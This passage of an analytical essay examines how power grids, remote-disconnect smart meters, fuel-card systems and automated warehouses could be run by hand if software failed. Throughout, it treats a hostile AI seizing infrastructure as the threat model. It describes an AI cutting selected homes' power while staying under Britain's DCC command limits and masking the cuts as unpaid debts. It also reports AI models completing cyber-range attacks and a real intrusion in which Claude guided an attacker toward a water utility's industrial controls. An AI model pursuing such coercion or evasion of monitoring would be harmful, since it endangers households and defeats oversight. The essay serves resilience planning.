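Manual control can also be too slow. Spain controlled its voltage partly with shunt reactors, which lower excess voltage and which operators connected by hand. When the voltage began its final rise, only about 58% of that capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E found that there was no time to connect the rest. The expert panel wants the reactors automated. That is sensible because a person can't react within seconds, but it makes one more part of the grid depend on software. The best arrangement is probably a reactor that switches automatically in normal times but that a worker on site can still operate with the software disconnected.

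The panel also recommended realistic black-start tests and joint restoration training at least every three years. It said grid operators and key power stations should have at least 24 hours of telephone service that doesn't rely on the public network. That would have lasted longer than the 18 and a half hours Spain took to restore nearly all demand. The Ukrainian companies restored power the same day, but two months later they still didn't have all their remote controls working.

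## Remote disconnection of electricity meters and failures of fuel cards

A remote disconnect can cut power to a single house, whereas switching off a feeder cuts power to whole streets. The switch is inside the electricity meter, between the street cable and the home's wiring, and responds to messages from the supplier. No other control over food, fuel or medicine acts so directly on a single home. A disconnection is also easy to reverse, unlike damage to machinery, so an AI that controlled the meters could restore a family's power within minutes of getting what it wanted.

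### Why suppliers wanted the switch

Suppliers wanted the remote switch mainly to collect debts. In much of Europe, they move customers who fall behind onto prepayment, where people buy electricity before they use it, instead of cutting them off. With older meters, this could require a court order and a home visit, and some customers threatened the staff who came. With a remote switch, suppliers can make the change by sending a message, as the Cambridge security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria explained in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010). The paper lists other uses, such as starting and stopping supply between tenants and sharing out power cuts house by house. The Register (2010) added that suppliers could more easily put persistent late payers on a higher tariff.

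In South Africa, smart meters are also meant to help end deliberate local power cuts. The state utility, Eskom, regularly switches off whole neighbourhoods where illegal connections overload the transformers. Eskom's *Group Annual Results and Summer Outlook* (2025) sets out a plan to end these cuts on 971 feeders by March 2027, partly by installing about 1.5 million smart meters.

Countries have made different choices about the switch.

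| Country | Meters with a remote switch | Limits on using it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Over 30 million | Debtors normally get 15 days at 15% of their usual maximum power before a full cut |
| France | About 37 million | Debtors normally keep a small supply (1 kVA) for 60 days first |
| Great Britain | Over 20 million | Suppliers use prepayment before disconnection, and a central body limits the number of commands |
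| Netherlands | None among newer meters | The government dropped the switch, partly for security |
| Germany | Not a standard part | Grid operators can slow heat pumps and car chargers but not cut off the home |

For an Italian home with the common 3 kW contract, 15% is 450 watts, enough for a fridge and some lights but not an oven. These rules apply to suppliers, but an intruder could ignore any that the meter doesn't enforce.

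The number of American meters that can be disconnected remotely is harder to establish. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Meter Installations Set to Surpass 3 Billion by 2030* (2025) puts smart meters at about 81% of North American electricity meters at the end of 2024, but some of those have no remote disconnection switch.

### The warning of 2010

Anderson and Fuloria worried that the remote switches in electricity meters could all open at once. Utilities were spending heavily to protect power stations and substations, but the new meters gave an attacker a way around those protections. Someone who took over the computers that send commands to the meters could switch off tens of millions of homes and lock the suppliers out. Electricians would then have to go from door to door, and replacing the meters would take years. A bad software update could do the same damage without an attacker.

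They also saw that the switch could be used to punish people. Britain was planning to route every command through one central system, which a government could use to cut off power to families who missed an energy-saving target. They saw no immediate threat of this, but an AI could use the same system to punish people for other reasons.

The obvious remedy, an emergency "on" button in every home, would also let people take electricity without paying. The paper therefore suggests several partial remedies. Two organisations might have to agree before a meter changes hands, an idea the researchers borrowed from the control of nuclear weapons. A backup key in a vault could override a stolen one. Equipment could cap the number of meters that anyone can take over in a day. Customers could get 14 days' notice of a switch to prepayment, which would expose a mass attack before it took effect, and a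 reserve of about 20 kWh that they could release by pressing a button. A typical British home uses around 2,700 kWh a year, so the reserve would last

20 / (2,700 / 365) ≈ 2.7 days.

### How Great Britain controls the switch

The British system, which began operating in 2016, includes versions of several of these ideas. The National Cyber Security Centre's set of requirements, *CPA Security Characteristic Electricity Smart Metering Equipment* (2021), lists secure control of supply among the meter's main purposes.

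To disconnect a home, the supplier sends a request to the Data Communications Company (DCC), which relays messages between suppliers and meters. The DCC turns the request into a command that the meter can read and sends it back to the supplier. The supplier checks the command and adds a digital signature, which proves who approved it. The DCC then adds its own cryptographic seal and passes the command to the meter, which checks the signature and the seal before opening the switch. So neither the supplier nor the DCC can disconnect a home alone, provided that the cryptography is secure and nobody has stolen the keys.

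The DCC also counts critical commands and quarantines any that exceed a supplier's limit. Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures* requires each supplier to state how many critical commands of each type it expects to send in a given period. If a supplier gives no number for a type, its limit for that type is zero. After commands are quarantined, the supplier has five days to send a signed file listing which to release and which to delete. Raising a limit takes up to 72 hours, or 24 if the supplier can justify the urgency. If a new limit seems inconsistent with the DCC's guidance, the DCC phones a senior person at the supplier, using contact details it already holds.

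A second set of limits covers all suppliers together. Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection* also provides for checks on the values inside a message. Those checks could help with another of Anderson and Fuloria's worries, that an attacker might drain people's prepaid credit by setting a very high price, without sending a disconnection command.

These limits do much more against a national blackout than against selective throttling. Suppose a supplier with 4 million customers may disconnect 500 a day. An intruder who stayed within the limit would need

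4,000,000 / 500 = 8,000 days,

or about 22 years, to cut off everybody. But the same intruder could cut off 3,500 chosen households in the first week, and the DCC's counters would show nothing unusual.

The meters communicate over a closed network instead of the internet, according to DCC's *Britain's secure smart meter network*. Some can't get a good signal, and ISPreview's *Energy Smart Meters May Soon Link via UK Home Broadband Connectivity* (2025) describes the idea of connecting them through the customer's own broadband. This would fix the signal problem but could expose the system to the public internet. A meter that has lost its connection can't receive a remote command to cut off the electricity.

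### When the supplier's own commands caused harm

Signatures and limits protect customers from forged commands and sudden floods of commands, but Britain's biggest controversy over the switch involved genuine ones. As energy prices rose sharply in 2022, suppliers moved many indebted customers to prepayment. Suppliers needed a magistrate's warrant to enter a home and replace an old meter, but they could change a smart meter to prepayment remotely, without a warrant.

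People with prepayment meters who can't afford more credit lose their supply without anyone deciding to disconnect them. The charity Citizens Advice estimated that 3.2 million people in Great Britain ran out of credit in 2022 because they couldn't afford to top up. Campaigners objected that a supplier switching a meter to prepayment remotely might never learn that someone in the house was ill or disabled.

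In February 2023 *The Times* reported that debt agents working for British Gas had broken into vulnerable people's homes to fit prepayment meters. Suppliers then suspended both forced installations and remote switching to prepayment without consent. Ofgem, the energy regulator, made new rules on both practices binding that November. Suppliers must first try at least ten times to contact the customer and must make a welfare visit. They can't force prepayment on some households, including those where somebody needs a continuous supply for health reasons.

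The welfare visit puts a person back into the disconnection process, which software had made almost free. It protects people from a careless supplier. It would protect them from an AI inside the supplier's computers only if the AI couldn't disconnect a meter without something from the visit, such as the visiting employee's signature.

### Meters that take typed codes

Many prepayment meters, especially in Africa and Asia, have no network connection. A customer pays at a shop or by phone, gets a 20-digit code that works only in their meter, and types it in to add the credit. Most such meters follow the Standard Transfer Specification (STS), which more than 500 utilities use, according to the South African Government's *MEC Mireille Wenger on deadline to update prepaid electricity and water meters*. British smart meters accept typed codes too, so customers can add credit when the network is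 down.

Nobody can switch off a meter of this kind remotely, but whoever controls the utility's vending system, the software that issues the codes, could refuse to sell to one meter number. The household could still use any credit it had already loaded, so a family with ten days' credit would have ten days to get help, whereas a remote switch gives no warning.

The vending system can also fail by issuing codes it should not. Eskom delayed its annual results in 2024 partly because it was investigating the "bulk generation" of illegal codes on its own system, according to the Mail & Guardian.

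### The rollover of November 2024

On 24 November 2024, STS meters around the world reached a limit that their designers had set in 1993. Each code contains the time of issue, counted in minutes from 1 January 1993, so that the meter can reject old codes. The STS Association, which manages the standard, explains that the count has 24 binary digits. It can therefore hold

2²⁴ = 16,777,216 minutes ≈ 31.9 years.

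The count reached its last minute at 20:15 on 24 November and then went back to zero. A meter still using the old count would treat every new code as out of date. To prevent this, customers had to enter two codes that moved the starting date to 2014, which puts off the problem until 2045.

South Africa had about 12 million of these meters (Parliament of South Africa, *CoGTA Committee Concerned About Looming Deadline Resetting Electricity Meters Process Still Incomplete*). In October, Eskom still had 2.9 million to update and municipalities had 600,000 (Daily Investor, 2024). On the day of the deadline, Eskom's dashboard showed 1.9 million remaining (BusinessTech, *Prepaid electricity ‘lifeline’ for South Africa*, 2024). Eskom's customers had therefore updated about a million meters in three and a half to eight weeks, or roughly 20,000 to 40,000 a day, mostly by typing in the codes themselves.

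The 1.9 million meters left over did not mean that 1.9 million homes lost power. Eskom (2024) counted about 1.7 million "zero buyers", customers who had stopped buying electricity. The Citizen's *Eskom’s prepaid meter conversion uncovers 400 000 new customers* lists damaged meters, illegal connections and unapproved codes as the reasons. The electricity minister, Kgosientsho Ramokgopa, pointed out that anyone whose wiring bypassed the meter wouldn't have noticed the rollover. But updated and expired meters would both reject illegal codes, which may be why about 400,000 former zero buyers became paying customers around the deadline.

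Customers who missed the deadline could not load new credit until they had updated their meters. Some queued for hours at Eskom's offices, and the company offered help until 13 December. In Johannesburg, the municipal utility City Power sent technicians to replace meters, according to Newsnote (2024). Utilities could keep issuing the special codes until 31 May 2025.

Few of the Eskom customers who missed the deadline seem to have updated their meters since. Eskom had 5.5 million customers buying on the new system at the deadline, and its 2025 results give 5.6 million updated active meters. The difference is about 100,000, though rounding makes that very approximate. For municipalities, Creamer Media's *Midvaal says all electricity prepaid meters in its areas of supply* (2024) reported more than 260,000 meters outstanding days before the deadline. In early December CoGTA (2024), the ministry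 responsible for local government, said that 5.4% of meters remained. This probably refers to the 4.6 million municipal meters, since 5.4% of those is about 250,000, close to the earlier figure. It can't refer to all 12 million meters in the country, because Eskom's zero buyers alone were about 14% of that total. Nobody published how many honest customers ran out of credit and lost power.

The rollover was an unusually easy test, because everyone involved had years of warning. Even so, six months beforehand the STS Association had failed to reach 21% of the organisations whose meters needed updating, according to its *Chairman’s Report* (2024). THISDAY's *Uncertainty as NERC’s Deadline for Meter Update Expires Today* (2024) reported that many people in Nigeria had still not heard about the update on deadline day.

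### Iran's fuel cards

Petrol sales can also depend on electronic authorisation. Iranian drivers use a smart card to buy a monthly ration of subsidised fuel. In 2021 the ration for a private car was 60 litres, at half the price of any fuel beyond it. On 26 October 2021 a cyberattack stopped the card system at all of the country's roughly 4,300 filling stations. The stations still had petrol in their underground tanks, but the pumps could not dispense it.

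Technicians disconnected pumps from the network so that stations could sell fuel at full price without cards. By the next morning, an official said that 80% of stations were selling again, although reporters in Tehran still found long queues, including one of 90 cars. Restoring card service took longer, and four days after the attack the state distribution company had reconnected about 3,200 stations, or 74%, to the central system.

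The oil minister, Javad Owji, said another failure on 18 December 2023 had affected about 70% of stations, which again switched to manual operation. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility and said it had deliberately spared some stations and warned the emergency services. If that is true, the attackers could choose which stations to stop but not which drivers to affect, because drivers could go to a station that still worked.

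Iranian stations recovered quickly because there were only a few thousand of them, with staff on site, and because a full cash price already existed. Neither reason would apply to a disconnected home. Attendants could take cash and fill the tank, whereas American pharmacists in 2024 had to trust that an insurer would pay later. Poorer drivers bore the cost, because 40 litres at the full price cost twice what they had budgeted.

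### A million visits

If remote commands no longer work, somebody has to visit each meter, just as each broken compressor needs its own repair crew. For a million meters and 500 technicians making 20 visits a day each, the number of days is

1,000,000 / (500 × 20) = 100 days.

The average household would wait 50 days. Twenty visits a day is a reasonable guess for simple resets, but replacing a meter takes longer. For comparison, Eskom plans to have smart meters in 6.2 million homes by March 2029, according to ITWeb. It had about 800,000 in late 2025, so it needs to install a little over 4,000 a day, less than half the 10,000 visits a day assumed here.

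| Change to the plan | Days for a million meters |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Technicians work street by street and make 40 visits a day | 50 |
| Other utilities and private firms lend 1,500 more technicians | 25 |
| Remote commands or typed codes restore 90% of homes first | 10 |

The last change does the most, because it spares most homes a visit. A clerk can read a 20-digit code to a customer over the telephone. If each call takes five minutes, including a check of the caller's identity, one clerk can handle 96 in an eight-hour day, and 500 clerks would need

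1,000,000 / (500 × 96) ≈ 21 days.

That is nearly five times as fast as 500 technicians, and clerks are much easier to recruit. The method works only if the meters accept typed codes and the utility still has a trustworthy way to generate them. Even then, a code that adds credit may not reverse a direct disconnection order.

Technicians can reduce the harm by visiting the most vulnerable households first, even if the total time stays the same. If 20,000 of the million homes have someone on medical equipment, 500 technicians can reach them all in two days, provided the utility has a list of those homes on paper or on a computer the intruder hasn't touched.

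A technician's visit doesn't always restore power. In Britain, a technician can use a hand-held terminal to load messages into a meter, but the messages come from the supplier. If the supplier can no longer send commands that the meter accepts as genuine, the technician has to fit a new meter or have a qualified electrician bypass the old one safely. The stock of spare meters may then matter more than the number of technicians. In South Africa, Eskom told Parliament in October 2025 that it didn't yet have all the meters it needed for its planned installations, even though it had years to get them.

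A selective cut would take far less work to reverse. A team of 500 technicians could reconnect the 3,500 households in the earlier example in less than a day, but it would be hard to get anyone to send them. If the AI also controlled the billing records, a call-centre worker would see an ordinary unpaid debt, and the family might stay without power until somebody compared the account with their bank statements.

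## Whether automated warehouses can still be run by hand

How much food staff could send out by hand depends first on how the warehouse stores it. Some newer warehouses keep food where nobody can reach it without working machinery.

### Three degrees of automation

In the least automated warehouses, people walk the aisles following software instructions from a headset or hand-held screen. If the software fails, they can fall back on clipboards and standing orders, because a person or a forklift can reach every case.

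In other warehouses, robots bring the shelves to the people. A low robot slides under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to a station where a worker takes out the goods. The software parks the units in blocks several deep, wherever there is room, so staff can't rely on where a unit was the day before. When the software stops, staff can switch off the robots and walk onto the floor, but they have to drag the outer units aside to reach the inner ones. They could probably keep some goods moving, though far fewer than before.

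Dense storage grids have no aisles at all. Plastic bins stand in tall stacks, packed side by side, and robots on rails above them lift bins out from the top. Ocado, a British online grocer, uses these grids and sells them to other retailers. Its robots carry groceries to stations where employees pack the orders, as Business Insider describes. Ocado's warehouse at Andover had 250,000 storage locations and more than 1,000 robots, according to Retail Gazette's *Ocado’s flagship automated warehouse ravaged by fire*. Suppose each location held one bin, and 20 teams with hoists could each lift out a bin every two minutes. Working round the clock, they would need

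250,000 × 2 / 20 = 25,000 minutes,

or about 17 days, to empty the grid. Much of the fresh food would have spoiled by then.

Tall pallet stores have a similar problem. At Aldi's new warehouse at Bardon in Leicestershire, chilled pallets are kept in high racks until automated shuttles fetch them, according to Retail Times' *Aldi begins fresh produce operations at UK’s largest automated supermarket warehouse* (2026). When it is fully running in 2027, the site will have about 1,000 staff and be able to handle nearly 7 million pallets a year, or 19,000 a day. That would be enough staff to move the pallets by hand. If one person with a pallet truck moves 20 pallets an hour, about 120 eight-hour shifts would cover a day's work. But none of those people could get a pallet down from the top of a rack. They could instead wheel pallets straight from a supplier's lorry to a shop's lorry without storing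 them, which would suit bananas if suppliers sent roughly the right amounts.

### Growth and closures

Most available figures come from companies' counts of their own sites. Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) lists 23 of its automated centres worldwide, with an average of 115 live modules (units of installed capacity), down from 122 a year earlier. Volumes at its centres outside Britain still grew by 27%. In 14 centres, robot arms now pick some of the goods directly on the grid, which reduces the number of people employed to pack.

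The fall in modules follows closures in North America. Kroger, the largest American grocery chain, had agreed in 2018 to build 20 centres with Ocado, according to Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B*. It had eight by November 2025, when it announced it would close those in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. Durbin's *Kroger closing automated fulfillment centers in Wisconsin, two other states* (2025) reported that Kroger had found it faster and cheaper to fill delivery orders in its shops. Kroger also dropped a planned Charlotte centre, according to Chain Store Age, and has delayed another in Phoenix by two years, according to Quilter's *Ocado results highlight just how challenging a year it has been* (2026). The Canadian chain Sobeys closed its Calgary centre.

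These closures improve manual fallback by returning work to aisles that people can walk. But they concern home delivery, where a robotic centre has to compete with a shop that already holds the food. Aldi's Bardon site supplies the shops themselves, so Kroger's experience is weak evidence of whether warehouses like Bardon will spread.

There is less public data on medicine warehouses. Drug wholesalers have long used machines that drop packs from vertical channels onto a conveyor, and staff can usually take packs out of the channels by hand. Three wholesalers distribute nearly all American prescription medicines, so the number of automated sites matters less than whether each wholesaler could run its sites without software.

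### What Ocado lost in two fires

Fires have twice stopped one of Ocado's grids while the company published its sales.

| | Andover, February 2019 | Erith, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Most of the building | Less than 1% of the grid |
| Normal work | About 10% of Ocado's orders | Up to 150,000 orders a week |
| Reported loss | 1.2% of the quarter's sales | About 300,000 orders, or £35 million |
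| Recovery | New centre open by September 2021 | First orders within a week; full capacity expected after four and a half months |

The Andover fire began in a corner of the grid and spread overnight, according to Ocado Group's *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019). Food Manufacture's *Warehouse fire deepens Ocado loss in 2019* (2020) puts the cost to the company at £111.8 million, including destroyed assets, before insurance payments. Yet customers lost fairly little. Ocado Group's *Q1 Trading Statement* (2019) covers 13 weeks, and the fire affected only the last four, so a 1.2% loss over the quarter means a loss of about 4% in those weeks. Barclays analysts quoted in ESM Magazine's *Ocado First Quarter Trading Statement* made a similar estimate. Andover had handled about 10% of orders, so Ocado's other sites evidently made up more than half of the shortfall.

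Some of that spare capacity belonged to the supermarket chain Morrisons, which also used Ocado's Erith centre and agreed to move out for a time, according to InternetRetailing.

The Erith fire, which began after three robots collided, did much less damage but led to more lost orders, at least in the first weeks. Within two days staff were using the site as a delivery depot for orders packed elsewhere, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). A grid warehouse can still serve as a depot when its robots have stopped, because a depot needs only floor space, vans and drivers.

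Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) gives an average of 338,000 orders a week for the quarter. Adding back the lost orders raises that to about 361,000, so the loss over the seven weeks after the fire was

300,000 / (7 × 361,000) ≈ 12%.

The fire may have cost Ocado more than £35 million in sales. Sales in those weeks were 19% lower than a year earlier, compared with 1.8% lower in the six weeks before the fire. If they had stayed 1.8% lower, Ocado would have taken about £54 million more. Part of the difference may be because England lifted most of its pandemic restrictions three days after the fire, which let people eat out more freely. Ocado therefore kept between 82% and 88% of its normal sales with one of its largest sites crippled.

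A fire is a poor stand-in for a software failure, though, because it stays in one building. Ocado's centres share a software platform, so a fault or an intruder there might stop several at once. An intruder could also leave the robots running and cancel only certain families' orders, as in any home-delivery system.

Sainsbury's, another British chain, had a problem closer to a failure of the automation itself. In October 2004 it wrote off about £260 million of computer systems and depot equipment, after goods got stuck in its new automated depots and shop shelves went empty. It also took on about 3,000 more shop staff. The write-off doesn't show what share of deliveries failed, so the case gives no value for m, the share of normal flow that people kept going.

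### What operators forget

Even where people can reach the goods, they may no longer know how to do the work. The psychologist Bainbridge explained why this is likely in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants and similar processes, where engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to take over when the automation fails.

Physical skill fades without use, so an expert operator who has spent a year watching a screen may have become a novice again. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects too far, so the process swings above and below the target. The out-of-practice operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation does.

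Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time. People can't reliably watch for a rare fault either, because their attention to a display on which little happens fails after about half an hour. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing them.

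The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge feared that the plants depended on skills later operators would never acquire. She proposed that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice with real faults.

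Later studies support parts of this argument. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even those who seldom flew by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and working out what to do next. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the clinics adopted it. The study only compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

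Neither study involved warehouses, and the comparison fits some warehouse jobs better than others. Taking a case of tins off a shelf is far easier than landing an aircraft, and a temporary worker can learn it in a day. Planning deliveries is more like the pilots' navigation, because somebody has to remember which shop's yard is too small for a long lorry and what must not travel next to the fish. A planner who has approved the computer's answers for ten years may never have learned these things.

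### Who assigns the lorries

Dispatchers decide which lorry takes which load, in what order it makes its stops, and which drivers still have legal hours left. A round of ten stops has about 3.6 million possible orders, and software searches for a good one. A person needs only a tolerable one. If hand-planned rounds take 15% longer, the same fleet delivers

1 / 1.15 ≈ 87%

of its normal load. Last week's route sheets would do better still for a supermarket, whose lorries visit the same shops every week. They would be little use to a general haulier with different customers every day.

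The number of dispatchers is a bigger worry. Suppose one person can manage 150 lorries with software but only 30 by hand. A firm with 1,500 lorries will employ ten dispatchers, who can direct only 300 lorries when the software fails. That gives an m of 0.2, even if every driver and lorry is available. Drivers who know their rounds could plan their own, which would help a great deal, and retired dispatchers might come back. But firms can run out of people who know how to dispatch long before anyone replaces the drivers.

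Software has also taken over some buying. Programs have reordered stock for decades, and since 2021 Walmart has used a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate terms with some suppliers. An AI agent that chooses the supplier, negotiates and places the order takes over more of the buyer's job. If it fails, a standing order can set the quantities for a week or so. But if the agent had been switching suppliers every few days, last month's order might go to a firm that no longer expects it, and there might be no human buyer left who knows whom to call.

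### Driverless trucks in 2026

Driverless freight has begun on a very small scale. Aurora, an American company that makes self-driving systems for trucks, had ten driverless trucks running in December 2025, then temporarily reduced the number, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*. In July 2026 it announced a second driverless fleet and a target of 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year (Aurora, 2026). Its rival Kodiak also planned to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). In August the two companies obtained California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters, the drivers' union, sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

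Some of these trucks carry food. McLane, a large distributor to restaurants and convenience stores, agreed in May to use Aurora's driverless trucks in Texas, at first between Dallas and Houston. In an earlier pilot with people supervising on board, the trucks delivered 1,400 loads, all on time. McLane's own drivers still make the local deliveries, according to FleetOwner's *McLane adopts Aurora driverless trucking for middle-mile freight efficiency*. If Aurora's system failed, McLane would have to find drivers for the motorway leg, but it would still have its local drivers, who know the restaurants.

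About 2 million people drive heavy trucks in the United States. If a driverless truck runs day and night and does the work of three drivers, 200 trucks replace 600 drivers, or 0.03% of the total. Aurora expected its contractor to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October. At that rate, replacing half the drivers would take more than three centuries, but if output doubled every year it would take between eight and nine years.

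### When too few people are left

Suppose driverless trucks do a share a of all haulage, and the remaining drivers can work 20% more hours in an emergency. If every driverless truck stops, the share of normal haulage that people can restore is

m = 1.2 × (1 − a), up to a maximum of 1.

| Share of haulage without drivers (a) | Share that people could restore (m) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 30% | 84% |
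| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 30% |
| 90% | 12% |

How low m can safely fall depends on what the lorries carry. If food, fuel and medicine make up 30% of all loads and human drivers carry those first, they could deliver all of them until driverless trucks did three quarters of the work. In practice they would fall short sooner, because fuel tankers need specially trained drivers and the remaining drivers might not live where they are needed.

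Former lorry drivers may also provide a reserve. During Britain's driver shortage in 2021, the government wrote to nearly a million holders of lorry licences to encourage them back. A licence doesn't prove that its holder has driven a lorry recently, and pay mattered too. Ocado was offering signing-on bonuses that autumn. Still, a country that automates its lorries will have many former drivers for a decade or two, and it could keep a list of them and pay for a refresher day each year. A similar reserve of workers could not run a dense storage grid by hand, because people can't reach the stock.

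The main argument against these worries is that companies keep manual capacity for ordinary business reasons. Kroger fills orders in its shops because it is cheaper, McLane keeps local drivers because no machine does their job yet, and Ocado could reroute Andover's orders because it had other centres. A sudden loss of manual capacity is therefore unlikely, and for transport the argument is convincing in 2026.

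The argument that old sites provide a fallback is less convincing for warehouses. An old site is a useful fallback only if it can run without the software that has failed, and companies often connect old and new sites to the same system. Companies also keep old sites only while those sites are profitable. In 2021 Ocado's oldest automated centre, at Hatfield, which used conveyors and cranes instead of a robot grid, increased its capacity and helped to cover for the Erith warehouse. Ocado closed Hatfield two years later and moved its work to a newer centre at Luton.

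## What tests show about AI attacks on industrial equipment

A warehouse or power station that people can't run by hand gives an AI leverage only if the AI can get into its controls. The best public evidence on whether AI could do this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has AI models attempt complete attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

### Seven models on two ranges

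AISI's study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, called ranges. The Last Ones simulates a company's office network and takes 32 steps to complete, while Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system and takes seven.

The models improved quickly on the office network. With 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 per run, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16. AISI found no point at which spending more stopped helping.

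The best single run reached step 22. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours to get that far and 14 hours to complete the whole range, so the last ten steps contain more than half of the work. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours, which suggests that these figures are rough.

On Cooling Tower, the industrial range, the newest models tested averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps out of seven, and no run got past the third. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed the range in April 2026, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck there too. These two failures are therefore almost no evidence of what either model could have done with the industrial controls.

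A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the industrial range in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Office network, 32 steps | Industrial range, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the seven models in the study | Not completed (best run 22 steps) | Not completed (best run 3 steps) |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
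| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the successes show that a model could complete the task in May, only a few months after the best models had been stopping at step three.

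### Why a range is easier than a real plant

In both of AISI's ranges, the model starts with access to the network. Nobody is defending the network, it lacks the defensive software that many companies run, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms.

The missing defenders matter most for a model that succeeds only some of the time. If each attempt has a 30% chance and failure costs nothing, the model can keep trying until it gets in. Suppose instead that defenders notice half of all failed attempts and shut the intruder out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then

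0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%.

If they notice nine failures in ten, it falls to about 32%, barely better than a single attempt.

Some evidence suggests that defenders would notice. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June study linked to the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested models on a separate set of ranges, some with defences. The models found real weaknesses and got past some defensive software, but they left warning signs, struggled with long chains of steps and performed very differently from run to run. *AgentCyberRange* described them as far from reliable at carrying out an attack from start to finish. That was fair in June, but OpenAI's newer models have since done much better on a harder network.

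### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from its hardest range so far. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a company network, not a power station. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. They spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

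GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

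No security team was watching the test, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had also turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the public version, but a better guide to what a hostile AI could do, because such an AI would have no reason to refuse its own plan.

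Zero Energy also has some bearing on industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 and the early Mythos Preview both got stuck on the ordinary IT systems in Cooling Tower, and the Astra models are evidently very good at getting through such systems. The Astra models would probably do at least as well on Cooling Tower as Mythos Preview did in May. But completing a seven-step simulation doesn't show that a model could control a real plant, which also has workers on site, mechanical gauges and equipment that its owners have altered over the years.

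Real networks can also be easier targets than simulated ones. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly using basic methods.

### The water utility in Monterrey

The best-documented real attempt to attack industrial equipment with an AI's help took place at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. An unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 and stole large amounts of data. The intrusion at the utility happened in January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

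Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files from the attacks, mostly harmful programs that AI had written. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models for analysis.

The attacker was looking for data to steal and seems not to have known that the utility's office network was connected to its industrial equipment. Claude identified the gateway between the two and explained that it was valuable. The attacker then told Claude to get through it, but the attempt failed because the utility's passwords were good enough. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything beyond the gateway.

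The case shows that a model can draw an attacker's attention to equipment the attacker had overlooked. It doesn't show that Claude could have operated the pumps, because Claude never reached them. It is somewhat reassuring that an ordinary precaution was enough to stop the login, but this is weak evidence about newer models, because the intrusion took place before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

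### Has a lack of engineering knowledge prevented sabotage?

Help Net Security, drawing on Kaspersky's review of industrial attacks, argues that a lack of knowledge about the machinery has hindered sabotage more than a lack of access. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but few attackers know how the machinery will respond, and learning that usually takes years in the industry.

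The intruder who ruined an Israeli food producer's compressors understood refrigeration. By contrast, ZionSiphon, a program aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, had finished code for spreading itself but unfinished code for changing anything at a plant. A programming error also made it delete itself before it reached the unfinished code.

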